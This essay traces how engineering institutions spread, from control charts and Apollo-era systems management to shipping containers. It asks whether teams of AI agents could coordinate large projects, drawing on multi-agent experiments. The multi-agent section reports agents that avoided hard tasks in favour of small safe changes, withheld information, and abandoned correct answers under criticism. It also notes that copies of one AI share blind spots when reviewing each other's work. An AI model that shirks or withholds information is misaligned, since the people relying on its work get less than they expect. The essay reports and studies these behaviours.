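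Shewhart's chart tells the operator when to leave the machine alone. He measures a small sample of n parts at intervals and plots the average against the limits

μ ± 3σ/√n

where μ is the usual average and σ the usual spread of single parts. If a rod is normally 10 mm thick with a spread of 0.02 mm, the limits for samples of four are 9.97 and 10.03 mm. As long as nothing has changed, and the variation follows the usual bell curve, an average falls outside them about once in 370 samples. If a worn tool shifts the process to 10.03 mm, half of the later averages will fall above the limit, and the operator will probably learn of it within a few samples.

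Shewhart published a full account of the method in 1931, but few factories used it. During the Second World War the American government taught it to thousands of employees at its suppliers. Many firms dropped it after the war, when they could sell almost anything they made. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who had worked with Shewhart, began lecturing in Japan in 1950, and manufacturers there adopted the method much more thoroughly. American industry returned to it in about 1980, after losing customers to Japanese competitors. An engineer can learn the formula in an hour, so its difficulty doesn't explain a gap of more than fifty years.

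### Missiles, Apollo and systems management

In 1954 the US Air Force put General Bernard Schriever in charge of developing an intercontinental missile, Atlas, as fast as possible. He had the parts, the factories and the launch sites developed at the same time, and hired a separate firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to make them fit together. Working in parallel saved years, but an engineer could change a component while colleagues elsewhere were still building to the old drawing. The first two Atlas missiles to fly, in 1957, both failed. In *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998), Thomas Hughes presents the project, which eventually involved some 70,000 people, as a new way of organising engineering.

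Stephen Johnson, in *The Secret of Apollo* (2002), describes the controls that grew out of such failures. Under configuration management, managers freeze an agreed version of the design. Anyone who wants to change it must submit a proposal to a board, listing the cost and the effects on the schedule and other parts. The board then makes sure that drawings, hardware and contracts change together. This slows each change but keeps thousands of builders working from the same design.

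General Samuel Phillips, who had used these methods on the Minuteman missile, brought them to NASA's Moon programme in 1964. At its peak, Apollo employed 400,000 people and needed more than 20,000 firms and universities, according to a passage that Ngo cites (Ngo and Yudkowsky). The methods did not prevent the fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts during a ground test. Reviewers had accepted a cabin that was filled with pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and landed people on the Moon thirty months after the fire.

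Some celebrated management methods may have done little for the engineering. In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), Harvey Sapolsky studied the US Navy's missile programme, which was famous for a scheduling technique called PERT. He concluded that PERT contributed little to the engineering but impressed politicians and rivals enough to protect the programme from interference. An AI that learned management from the programme's publicity would overestimate how much PERT helped the engineering.

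European engineers had the American example to follow, but their governments were reluctant to give a joint organisation the authority it needed. In the 1960s several countries built a rocket called Europa together, with a British first stage, a French second and a German third. The joint organisation had little power over national contractors, and the stages fitted together badly. No Europa rocket put a satellite into orbit. Johnson argues that Europe succeeded once it adopted American-style management and gave a joint body the authority to use it, as it did with the European Space Agency from 1975.

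### The shipping container

Before containers, dockers loaded ships by hand, one crate or sack at a time, and a ship could spend as long in port as at sea. Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company, loaded 58 truck-sized metal boxes onto a converted tanker, the *Ideal X*, which left Newark for Houston on 26 April 1956. Marc Levinson reports in *The Box* (2006) that loading the *Ideal X* cost under 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on a medium-sized ship.

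The container was simple, but it saved little unless ships, cranes, lorries and trains could all handle it. The early companies had bought containers of different lengths, and each wanted its own to become the standard. Committees argued through most of the 1960s about lengths and the metal corner fittings that cranes grip. McLean helped by giving up the rights to his company's patented fitting. Dockers saw that most of their work would disappear. Unions on the American west coast accepted machinery in 1960 in exchange for a fund that paid for income guarantees and early retirement, while London dockers refused to handle containers at the new Tilbury terminal for about two years. Until Congress loosened the rules in 1980, American regulators also set land freight rates according to what was in the container, which removed part of the advantage of using one.

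The share of countries with container ports rose from about 1% in 1966 to nearly 90% by 1983 (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2016, *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*). Container shipping required new ships and rebuilt harbours, yet it spread faster than a statistical chart that needed only paper.

| Invention | Problem that prompted it | First working version | General use | Interval | Main causes of delay |
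|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway divisions and regular reporting | Collisions, and high costs on long lines | 1841 | 1880s | about 40 years | Trial and error, resistance from staff and managers |
| Interchangeable parts | Muskets that armies could not repair in the field | 1785 by hand, 1826 with machines | 1913 in mass-produced cars | 128 or 87 years | Tools and know-how, cost, resistance from craftsmen |
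| Statistical quality control | Late discovery of faults, needless adjustment | 1924 | 1940s, then again from about 1980 | about 20 or 55 years | Little pressure to adopt it |
| Systems management | Missile failures and uncoordinated changes | 1954 | 1964 at NASA, 1975 in the European Space Agency | 10 or 21 years | Governments' reluctance to share authority |
| Shipping container | Slow and costly loading by hand | 1956 | about 1983 | about 27 years | Standards, dock labour, regulation, new ports |

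The intervals are rough, because it takes judgement to say when an invention came into general use, and most of these inventions had forerunners. They also come from famous successes. Nobody keeps a similar record of the institutions people needed but did not think of, so these cases may make ideas look easier to find than they are.

### A trial in Indian textile mills

From history alone, it is hard to separate the effect of a management practice from the effect of the people who chose it. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) separated them with an experiment that offered large textile firms near Mumbai free help from an international consultancy. Of 66 suitable firms, 17 took part, with 20 plants between them. All 20 plants got a month of diagnosis. Fourteen plants, randomly assigned by firm, then got four months of help adopting 38 practices, while the other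 six served as the comparison group.

The practices were standard in modern factories. Managers were to record each defect and its cause, maintain looms on a schedule, label and count the yarn in the storeroom, and hold daily meetings about the results. Before the trial, some plants had yarn rotting in unsorted heaps, and about a fifth of the workforce was checking and mending cloth.

Plants that got the full help raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Defects fell by more than 40%, stocks of yarn shrank, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants than the others. The researchers estimated that profit rose by around $300,000 a year per plant, more than the help would have cost. The sample was small, and firms that accept free advice may differ from those that refuse it. Still, random assignment makes it hard to explain the gap by anything other than the help.

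The owners had missed out on this money mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices. Others had heard of them but did not believe they would raise profits, often because their cloth was no worse than that of nearby mills. Competition did little to correct them, because high tariffs kept out foreign cloth and a well-run firm could not easily grow and displace the others. Owners trusted only relatives with senior jobs, since courts were slow and an outside manager who stole might never be punished. The number of men in the owning family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

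For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the mills about nine years after the project began. The treated plants were still better managed, and the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but much less to other firms. About half of the practices adopted in the original plants had lapsed, often because a manager had left or the directors no longer had time for them.

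### What set the pace

Thinking of the solution was rarely the slow part. The Western Railroad had its new rules within two months, and Shewhart's idea fit on a page. Interchangeable parts were the main exception, because engineers spent decades learning by trial how to make machines hold a tolerance. Systems management falls in between. Its rules were simple, but people learned which ones they needed only after losing missiles.

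Most of the remaining time went into getting others to adopt what already worked. In the mills and with the control chart, ignorance or complacency held up cheap improvements for a long time. People understood air brakes and containers well enough but disagreed about who would pay or lose work, and only a law, a strike or a settlement resolved the disputes. War and rich public customers shortened several of the delays. The Pentagon, for example, could require its contractors to use configuration management, but nobody had similar power to make mill owners count their yarn.

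An AI could therefore shorten some of these delays much more than others. It would have helped the Indian mill owners most directly. The consultants spent an average of 781 hours on each fully treated plant, and an AI adviser could offer much of the analysis to every mill in the country at little cost. The owners might not believe it, though, since three-quarters of the firms didn't take up the free offer of human help. A better argument wouldn't have persuaded a docker that containers were good for him, either. It might have led to a better settlement, and sooner, but someone would still have had to pay for it.

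### Whether AI would start where people left off

People had to invent the division, the gauge and the change board. An AI model learns about all three from its training text, along with many standards, manuals and accident reports. A manager starting an organisation made up mostly of AI agents can therefore begin with rules that railways took forty years to settle on. The agents will not go on strike, and she can give every copy the same instructions on the same day.

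Copying may also change the problem of tacit knowledge. Britain had to hire Burton because he could not write down everything he knew. If an AI learns a skill through practice, the skill is stored in its trained network, so copies of the network have it too, even if nobody can put it into words. The AI must still learn the skill once, which for factory work means spending time on a factory floor. A rival company with a different model would have to repeat that learning.

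The written record is less instructive than its size suggests. It contains PERT's reputation as well as Sapolsky's doubts about the method, and for decades its descriptions of McCallum's chart were second-hand. It has more on what companies announced than on how their fitters filed parts to fit. Existing rules also developed in response to human failures. The rule that every employee answers to one superior, for example, suits workers who forget, get tired and resent confusion. AI agents fail in other ways, such as when many make the same mistake, and some of the rules they need may become clear only after something has gone wrong.

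The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a related reason for caution. It describes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, because they also condense vast amounts of information into a usable form. They could read every hourly report on a railway, so the board wouldn't have to rely on a few averages. But a statistical model trained to do well on average trades accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones, and it may not indicate when a case is unusual. The institutions in the table exist largely to deal with unusual cases, such as the late train or the altered component.

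How far AI could surpass human achievements depends partly on why humans achieved so much. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo argues that culture explains much of it. Human brains are bigger than chimpanzee brains but otherwise very similar, and he thinks the two lineages separated too recently for a wholly new way of thinking to be likely. He emphasises small adaptations that make children pay attention to language and imitate others, together with a rich culture to learn from. Culture accumulates only if each generation passes it on accurately, so a modest improvement in copying could have caused a very large change. Ngo infers that AI will not repeat this jump, because AIs learn from human culture from the beginning and later systems can't gain it as something new.

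His evidence is indirect. He predicts that chimpanzees with the same inclination to learn from others, raised in human surroundings, could do a range of paid jobs. The closest real cases are apes such as Washoe, whom researchers raised in a human household. He finds the results of these experiments moderately impressive but very uncertain, and probably biased towards positive findings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, replied in another conversation with Ngo that AI will have advantages human history lacked. Human brains can't be enlarged or joined together at will, while an AI might run on more hardware, which he compared to communication between humans, "but squared". He also thinks complicated systems tend to contain thresholds, so if culture was one for humans, we should expect other strange ones in the history of AI, without knowing in advance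 what they will be. Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's document, suggested that one might be a "super-culture" that would not work with human members.

Ngo made two objections. The first was that, in 2021, it was hard to improve a network's performance by giving it more computing power while it ran. This objection is much weaker now that models reason at length before answering and companies run many copies side by side. The second, which has held up better, was that people will do whatever AI can't yet do, so its effects should grow gradually. Early humans changed so abruptly because they had no other species to do what they couldn't or to learn a culture from.

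Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expects AI to have little effect on economic output until it can do without the human economy. Until then, he thinks firms will add one AI ability to a mostly human business, collect the profit and leave the rest alone, much like the mill owners who were content to be no worse than their neighbours. He also believes that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, and that countries which copy only the papers and degrees gain little. If he is right, that counts against the idea that AI inherits everything important by reading, though he did not draw that conclusion.

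The history of interchangeable parts fits both men's views. For decades, Singer's fitters did the work that its machines couldn't, and output grew smoothly. Reducing the number of parts that needed filing saved some labour, but a moving line was impractical as long as workers regularly had to stop and file. Once the parts were reliably uniform, assembly time fell by almost nine-tenths within a year. A firm that hands its work to AI piece by piece could likewise see modest gains while people still have to repair the output at every stage, and a much larger gain once they no longer need to.

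## Whether many AI agents can work together on one large system

A company that hands most of its engineering to AI agents must still coordinate their work. Dividing people into teams reduces the work of coordination but doesn't eliminate it, while copies of a single AI might avoid most of it. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) begins with the advantages of size. A firm pays for a design or a factory once and can spread the cost over more sales as it grows. Some products, such as telephone networks, also become more useful to each customer as others join.

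Merging can also remove a waste that arises when one monopoly sells to another. Suppose one firm makes motors for $20 each, and another turns them into pumps at no further cost and sells 100 − P pumps a day at a price of P dollars. The motor maker earns most by charging $60 per motor, and the pump maker then earns most by charging $80 per pump, so customers buy 20 pumps a day. If the firms merge and pass motors along at cost, their most profitable pump price is $60. Customers then buy 40 pumps a day, and the firms' joint profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600 a day.

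Yet firms stop growing. Wei Dai's explanation is that coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, and past a certain size they cancel the gains from growth. He focuses on the costs that arise when people have different aims. A manager who wants a bigger department may overstate how many people it needs. Head office knows this, so it pays for audits and budget reviews, and honest managers spend time proving their honesty. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but has interests of their own.

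If every worker were a copy of one AI, and each copy tried to do what the chief executive wanted, she could ask a copy how many others it needed and believe the answer. Such a company would avoid nearly all the costs that come from differing aims, so it could keep growing long after a human one had stopped. Wei Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that, unlike human workers, the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own.

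The argument depends on two disputable assumptions: that differing aims cause most of the difficulty of coordination, and that copies of an AI share their aims in practice as well as in theory.

### Differences of information

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but replied that workers with the same aims would still have different information. When he worked in large companies, he shared the company's goals, but its plan, as far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might be less efficient than letting people work with a partial view, even if they all had identical aims.

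Wei Dai answered with the economist Robin Hanson's idea that a firm could run each division like a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only where the divisions gain by acting together. Shah objected that the divisions would stop competing with outside firms, so the firm would lose the evidence from seeing who fails. Wei Dai thought separate accounts for each division could supply that evidence. Shah became more convinced that principal-agent problems are the larger obstacle. Wei Dai remained somewhat doubtful, because Hanson had also said that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly.

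Hanson's divisions would suit a firm that sells both cookers and insurance. They help less with an aircraft, because the wing has no customers of its own and a heavier engine changes the loads on it. Much of the work in large-scale engineering involves dependencies like this between parts.

A survey of student engineers gives some idea of how much trouble people have working together even when they broadly want the same thing. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (Sadik, Joublin and colleagues, 2026) reports 104 responses from 14 teams that had built rovers for a European competition. Many teams estimated that they spent 20–40% of their time redoing earlier work. About half of the respondents reported misunderstandings, and about half reported late or missing updates. When asked about conflicts, 42% mentioned subsystems that didn't fit together. These are students' own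 estimates, and some group leaders also complained of absent or unreliable members, which is closer to a difference of aims. But a student can build a part to an outdated drawing while fully sharing the team's goal.

### One large mind or many copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that AI, unlike human brains, can "scale and mesh," which suggests another way around the information problem. Human engineers have to share what they know in words, and most of it gets lost. If developers could enlarge one AI until it held the whole design, the work would not depend on communication between colleagues.

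Richard Ngo compares a single AI system with a collective of separate AIs in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). Modules trained together as one system fit each other closely and can pass information in their own formats. He says this is why doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than bringing in a second person to help. A collective loses some of that efficiency but is easier to reorganise. Its members could redesign their own rules of debate or reporting, much as people have found it easier to improve their institutions than their brains.

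Ngo also doubts that the members of a collective would always want the same thing. If developers train them as a group, it is hard to tell which member caused a success. He mentions a known case in which one agent's clumsy first attempts at a new skill disrupt the others, which lowers the group's reward and teaches the agent not to try. Today's systems are mostly collectives in his sense, because companies train one model and then run many copies that exchange text. Yudkowsky's claim therefore concerns machines that developers might build, and the experiments below can't refute it.

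Another objection is that copies are not the best workforce. Eric Drexler has argued for many specialised AI services, each trained for its own task. Shah pointed out that Wei Dai's argument wouldn't apply to these services, since their different training would probably give them different aims. Wei Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect competition to favour the copies. He thinks a copy could learn a speciality and still keep the aims it shares with the other copies. Software emulations of human brains would lack this advantage, because choosing the best person for each task would also mean choosing people with different values.

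### Hayek's case for local decisions

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the knowledge needed is scattered among people who each see only their own circumstances. A shopkeeper knows which stock is left over, and a shipper knows which lorry is travelling half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words or goes out of date within hours. Even if it all reached the planner, no single mind could work through it.

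Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how much of the argument still holds if AI can do all the cognitive work that people can. They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as those of a café chain. Central control lets the cafés act together, but a manager who controls nothing has less reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she can't pass on what she knows, headquarters gains nothing by taking control of the café, and local control is better.

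If AI can record her knowledge and send it to headquarters, the balance changes. Let N be the number of cafés and K the number whose information headquarters can process. Let λ be the factor by which acting together raises the value of extra effort, and α the share of that value a manager could produce without headquarters. Central control is then certain to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

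With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, acting together must make effort about 12 times as valuable to meet the condition if headquarters can process information from ten of them. If it can process information from all 100, an increase of about 20% is enough. AI can read far more than a manager can, which raises this capacity, K, so the model predicts larger firms and less freedom for local managers.

The result would be stronger if the agents were copies of one AI. In the model, local control helps partly by giving managers a reason to make an effort, and a copy that already shares headquarters' aims would not need one. This argument and Wei Dai's therefore support each other. But even when α is zero, the condition still contains N/K, which corresponds to Shah's objection that headquarters has to be able to process what its units know.

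Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several forces against centralizing decisions. Models trained on common cases do worse on rare ones. A message can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to decide some things alone. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, even for machines, and laws may require a human decision. Their early evidence for centralization comes mainly from retail. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to schedule when its shops mixed dough and handed out free samples, and Walmart linked its stores by satellite so that central managers could choose what each one stocked.

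Those cases show that central control can work where thousands of similar units do similar things every day. A large engineering project is less repetitive, and much of its local knowledge doesn't exist when the work begins. When a test team discovers that a bracket cracks in the cold, somebody has to realise that the fuel line's designers need to know. Headquarters could read every test report and still miss the connection.

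### Experiments with small teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest teams, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. In centralised teams, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams had a leader but also allowed some direct discussion among members.

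Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). All the agents in a team worked on the same assignment, so differing aims are unlikely to explain a loss in performance.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
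| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to one agent's success rate, so the best team in financial analysis raised success from 35% to 63%. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the leader combines what they find. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had anything useful to do. The messages between them used up tokens that the crafter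 needed for thinking.

The arrangement also affected how errors spread. Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination failures multiplied errors by 17.2 among agents that worked independently, but by 4.4 when a leader checked their work. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' logs, and they make the problem seem larger than it was. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did, and the spread of errors did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. The better supported result is that teams stopped helping on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

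Communication grew faster than team size. The number of turns a team took rose with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. A firm would like that factor to be two, though it would reach four if every pair of agents communicated. Because the budget was fixed, each agent had little left for its own work once a team had more than three or four members.

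The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it tests only whether a team beats one agent with the same budget. A company in a hurry would often accept ten times the cost to finish in a third of the time, and the comparison doesn't show whether a team could do that. It was also limited to teams of at most nine agents, models from 2025, and tasks that one agent could at least attempt alone, which isn't true of building an operating system or a power grid.

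Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. This is weak evidence for an ideal team size, since an agent can also use few tokens because it has little to do, and total token use kept rising as teams grew. The researchers then tried a structure that Brooks had recommended for programmers, in which specialists work around a coordinator and talk to each other only when they must. Quality was competitive with other systems and token use was similar, but the work took longer.

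### How agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of failure in records of agents at work. Experts read about 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which the team then used to classify failures in 1,642 records from seven systems. The design of the system accounted for 44% of the failures, as when an agent ignored its role or didn't recognize when to stop. Another 32% arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or failed to ask about an unclear request. The remaining 24% were failures to check the result properly.

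Most of the models were from about the same generation as GPT-4o (2024), and newer ones probably lose track of a conversation less often. But Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison with human organisations, which can fail catastrophically when badly structured, even if their members are sophisticated.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses the same records to estimate how often a handoff goes wrong. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, the typical record contained 14 handoffs, and 62% of the records contained a failure between agents. If the risk is the same at every handoff and the failures are independent, each handoff goes wrong about 7% of the time. At that rate, a project with 100 handoffs would complete all of them without a failure about once in a thousand attempts.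 Agents can notice and repair a bad handoff, so the project won't necessarily fail that often. But the estimate suggests why a system with more agents needs more checking, even if each agent is as good as before.

Some failures depend on agents having different aims. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that hold private information and work for different people. It finds failures absent from the records of Cemri and colleagues, because they can arise only when agents have separate employers, private information or separate machines. Copies that all work for one firm would avoid many of these failures, as Wei Dai expects. Other failures occur in both settings, such as accepting a result without rechecking it.

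Agreement among agents can also make their forecasts worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which one agent had the right answer but gave it up after the others criticized it. On another question, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned thin evidence from the earlier ones into a confident forecast. These two cases don't show how common the problem is.

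### Large programs by parallel agents

Early in 2026, two companies tried much larger projects. One of them, Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, set agents to build a web browser from scratch. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once, according to an interview with Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

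In the first arrangement, the agents had equal status and chose tasks from a shared file, which an agent had to lock while it made changes. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project made no progress for long periods.

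These agents behaved much like employees who shirk, although they had no careers to protect and no reason to deceive anybody. Wei Dai's argument assumes that the copies are really trying to do what the chief executive wants. But training can give every copy the same habit of playing safe, and then no copy takes on the hard part.

Lin's team solved most of the problem with a hierarchy. Planning agents studied the code, created tasks and could appoint further planners for particular areas. Worker agents each completed one task without talking to other workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The planners divided the work well enough that most changes didn't conflict. The team also removed an integrator role, meant to resolve conflicts and check quality, because it held up more work than it saved. The divisions and reporting resembled McCallum's, though the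 engineers arrived at them within weeks.

The agents had a lot to work from. Lin gave them the published standards for web pages and JavaScript, which people had spent decades writing. They could compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones, and the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of faulty code. Nobody steered them during a run, and Lin could only stop it. The resulting browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN slowly, with JavaScript switched off, and he never meant it for real use. In a separate Cursor project, agents rewrote part of the company's own product over three weeks. The new code passed its early tests but still needed careful human review.

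Willison was surprised that the agents could submit code that didn't compile. Requiring every change to be perfect would have forced them to wait for each other, so Lin accepted a steady rate of small errors that later changes soon repaired. This works for mistakes that a compiler finds in seconds, but it would work poorly for pouring foundations, where mistakes are harder to find and fix.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes an Anthropic project in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions for a processor. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of roughly $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' tests and working environment rather than directing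 them step by step. The agents had a published standard for C, large collections of existing tests, and GCC, a mature compiler whose results they could compare with their own.

Carlini's agents had no leader and claimed tasks by creating lock files, much like the arrangement that had failed at Cursor. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so adding more agents didn't help. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. Each agent could then look for bugs in a different set of files. This closely matches Kim and colleagues' results, because the agents worked well in parallel once a person had found a way to divide the task.

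In July 2026 Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to Rust. A port has an even fuller specification than a compiler, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they can be used to check either version. Sumner also created the original, so few people could have been better placed to supervise the work.

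All these projects began with an unusually exact definition of success, and people had already worked out many of the boundaries between the parts. Web standards, for example, separate the rules for choosing a page element from the rules for laying it out, and some of Lin's planners divided their tasks the same way. The builds are therefore strong evidence that hundreds of agents can share a large, well-defined job, but much weaker evidence that agents could find the right way to divide a system nobody has built before.

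### What copies save and what they share

A firm has almost no need to recruit copies of an AI, bargain over their pay or wait for them to learn the trade. Briefing them also takes less work. A comment on *AGIs as collectives* points out that one can duplicate an AI at any moment. If a planner spent a day studying a project, a firm could make a hundred copies that all started with what the planner knew, whereas Brooks's newcomers had to take up their colleagues' time to learn the same things.

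From then on, the copies learn different things. If one changes an interface, the others are out of date until they hear about it, and reading a hundred colleagues' reports takes computing power even when every report is honest. Some tasks also have to wait for others. Both problems appear in the experiments, and neither comes from differing aims. The Minecraft teams did worse because they divided steps that depended on each other, and Cursor's agents spent most of their time waiting for a file.

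Copies of a model have less trouble with unspoken assumptions. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported thruster effects in imperial units while another team's expected metric. Two copies of a model would probably have assumed the same units. But if both copies misread a requirement the same way, their parts will still fit together, and the mistake may not appear until someone uses the system. Different people would be more likely to disagree about the requirement, which would expose the mistake.

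Shared blind spots also weaken checking by copies of the same AI. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults. If copies missed faults independently, two copies would both miss only 1%, and three would all miss 0.1%. If half of the misses come from a blind spot that every copy has, about 5% of faults would get past all the copies, whether there are three or a thousand.

Using different models might reduce the blind spots, but the results so far are mixed. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model, and the decentralised ones did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member. Lin, by contrast, found that some models planned better than others and chose a model for each role. Neither tested whether a second model catches the mistakes that copies of the first all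 miss. A firm that uses a different model to check the work also loses part of the advantage Wei Dai sees in copies, since it can no longer assume that the checker and the builders have the same goals.

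## The difficulty of saying what should be built

A common objection to the idea that AI would speed up engineering at scale is that an AI can only scale what somebody has specified, and people can't state in advance everything they want from a large system. Compilers and browsers have published standards, for example, but nobody has written anything comparable for a city's next hospital or a country's new power grid.

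The first half of the objection is not literally true. If a client doesn't mention door handles, a builder fits ordinary ones, and an AI could make the same sort of guess. But every gap in the specification forces a choice between asking, which takes people's time, and guessing, which sometimes goes wrong. Wrong guesses do more damage at large scale. Someone who makes a spray pump for a neighbour can ask what she will put in it. Suppose instead that a company makes 300 million pumps from a specification that doesn't mention bleach, which ruins the seal. If one buyer in a hundred fills the pump with bleach, three million pumps will fail, however fast the factory makes them.

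### Why people leave things out

Clients often haven't worked out what they want. Brooks argues in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that a client usually doesn't know which questions the designers need answered. Even a request to make a new system work like the old paper one is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. People find it hard to imagine a complex program in action, so they learn what they want by trying it, and then think of new uses for it. The Space Shuttle's main flight software first flew in 1981, and NASA later wanted more from it, including changes to engine control, more landing sites and, after the Challenger accident, many new safety features (National Academies, *Statistical Software Engineering*, 1996).

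Other knowledge exists but is tacit. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had personal contact with people who had a working laser. Some builders had got important details right without knowing that those details mattered, so they could not have put them in a specification.

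Local knowledge is easier to put into words, but people may not think to mention it. Someone who asks an AI for an electrical substation "built like an ordinary warehouse" may forget to say that the site gets heavy snow, or that the laboratory next door has sensitive instruments. An AI can learn some of this by watching people work, but it will see their makeshift choices mixed in with their intended ones. If a team used a cable twice as thick as necessary because the right one was out of stock, an AI that copied the team's prototype might order the thick cable a thousand times.

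Sometimes people know what they want but disagree with each other. Suppose a region must choose between a high dam, a low dam and no dam, and three groups of equal size vote. Farmers want as much stored water as possible, so they rank the high dam first and no dam last. Fishing towns downstream want the low dam to stop floods, but would rather have no dam than a high one, which would also block the fish. Villagers in the valley would lose their homes to either dam. They want no dam, but if they have to move, they prefer the high one because it would earn enough to compensate them properly. A majority then prefers the high dam to the low one, the low dam to none, and no dam to the high one. Telling an AI to build what most people want doesn't identify which option to choose, however well it understands them, because a majority prefers something else to each one. *Incomplete Contracting and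 AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest on individual satisfaction alone, so somebody has to make a collective judgment about which values to pursue.

Finally, some conditions appear only when the system is in use. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about half a minute after lift-off. Easterbrook (2005) explains that its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and was kept because engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well. Ariane 4's engineers had calculated that one number could never grow too large for the space reserved for it. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and the number overflowed. The guidance unit then shut down, because its designers had assumed that any fault would be a random hardware failure and that a backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had already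 failed in the same way. The main computer treated an error message as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go. The specification had been adequate for Ariane 4, but nobody had recorded that it depended on that rocket's path.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks divides the difficulties of software into essence and accidents, terms he takes from Aristotle. The essential difficulty is working out the concepts: what data the program holds, how the items relate, and what should happen in each case. Accidental difficulties are incidental ones that come from the tools of the day, such as having to translate an idea into instructions for a particular processor.

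High-level programming languages removed much of the accidental difficulty, and Brooks reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He expected later tools to achieve less because there was less left to remove. By Amdahl's law again, a tool that eliminates only accidental work can give a tenfold gain only if that work is at least nine-tenths of the total. Brooks doubted that the share was that high, and in 1987 he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. He applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, writing that the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

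The AI Brooks had in mind consisted mostly of expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. Building one required finding experts who could explain why they did things, which Brooks considered a serious obstacle. A generally capable AI could also work on what he called the essence of software, its conceptual design. It could propose concepts, find contradictions between requirements and redesign the whole program when a requirement changed. Brooks's argument therefore doesn't put a general limit on such an AI.

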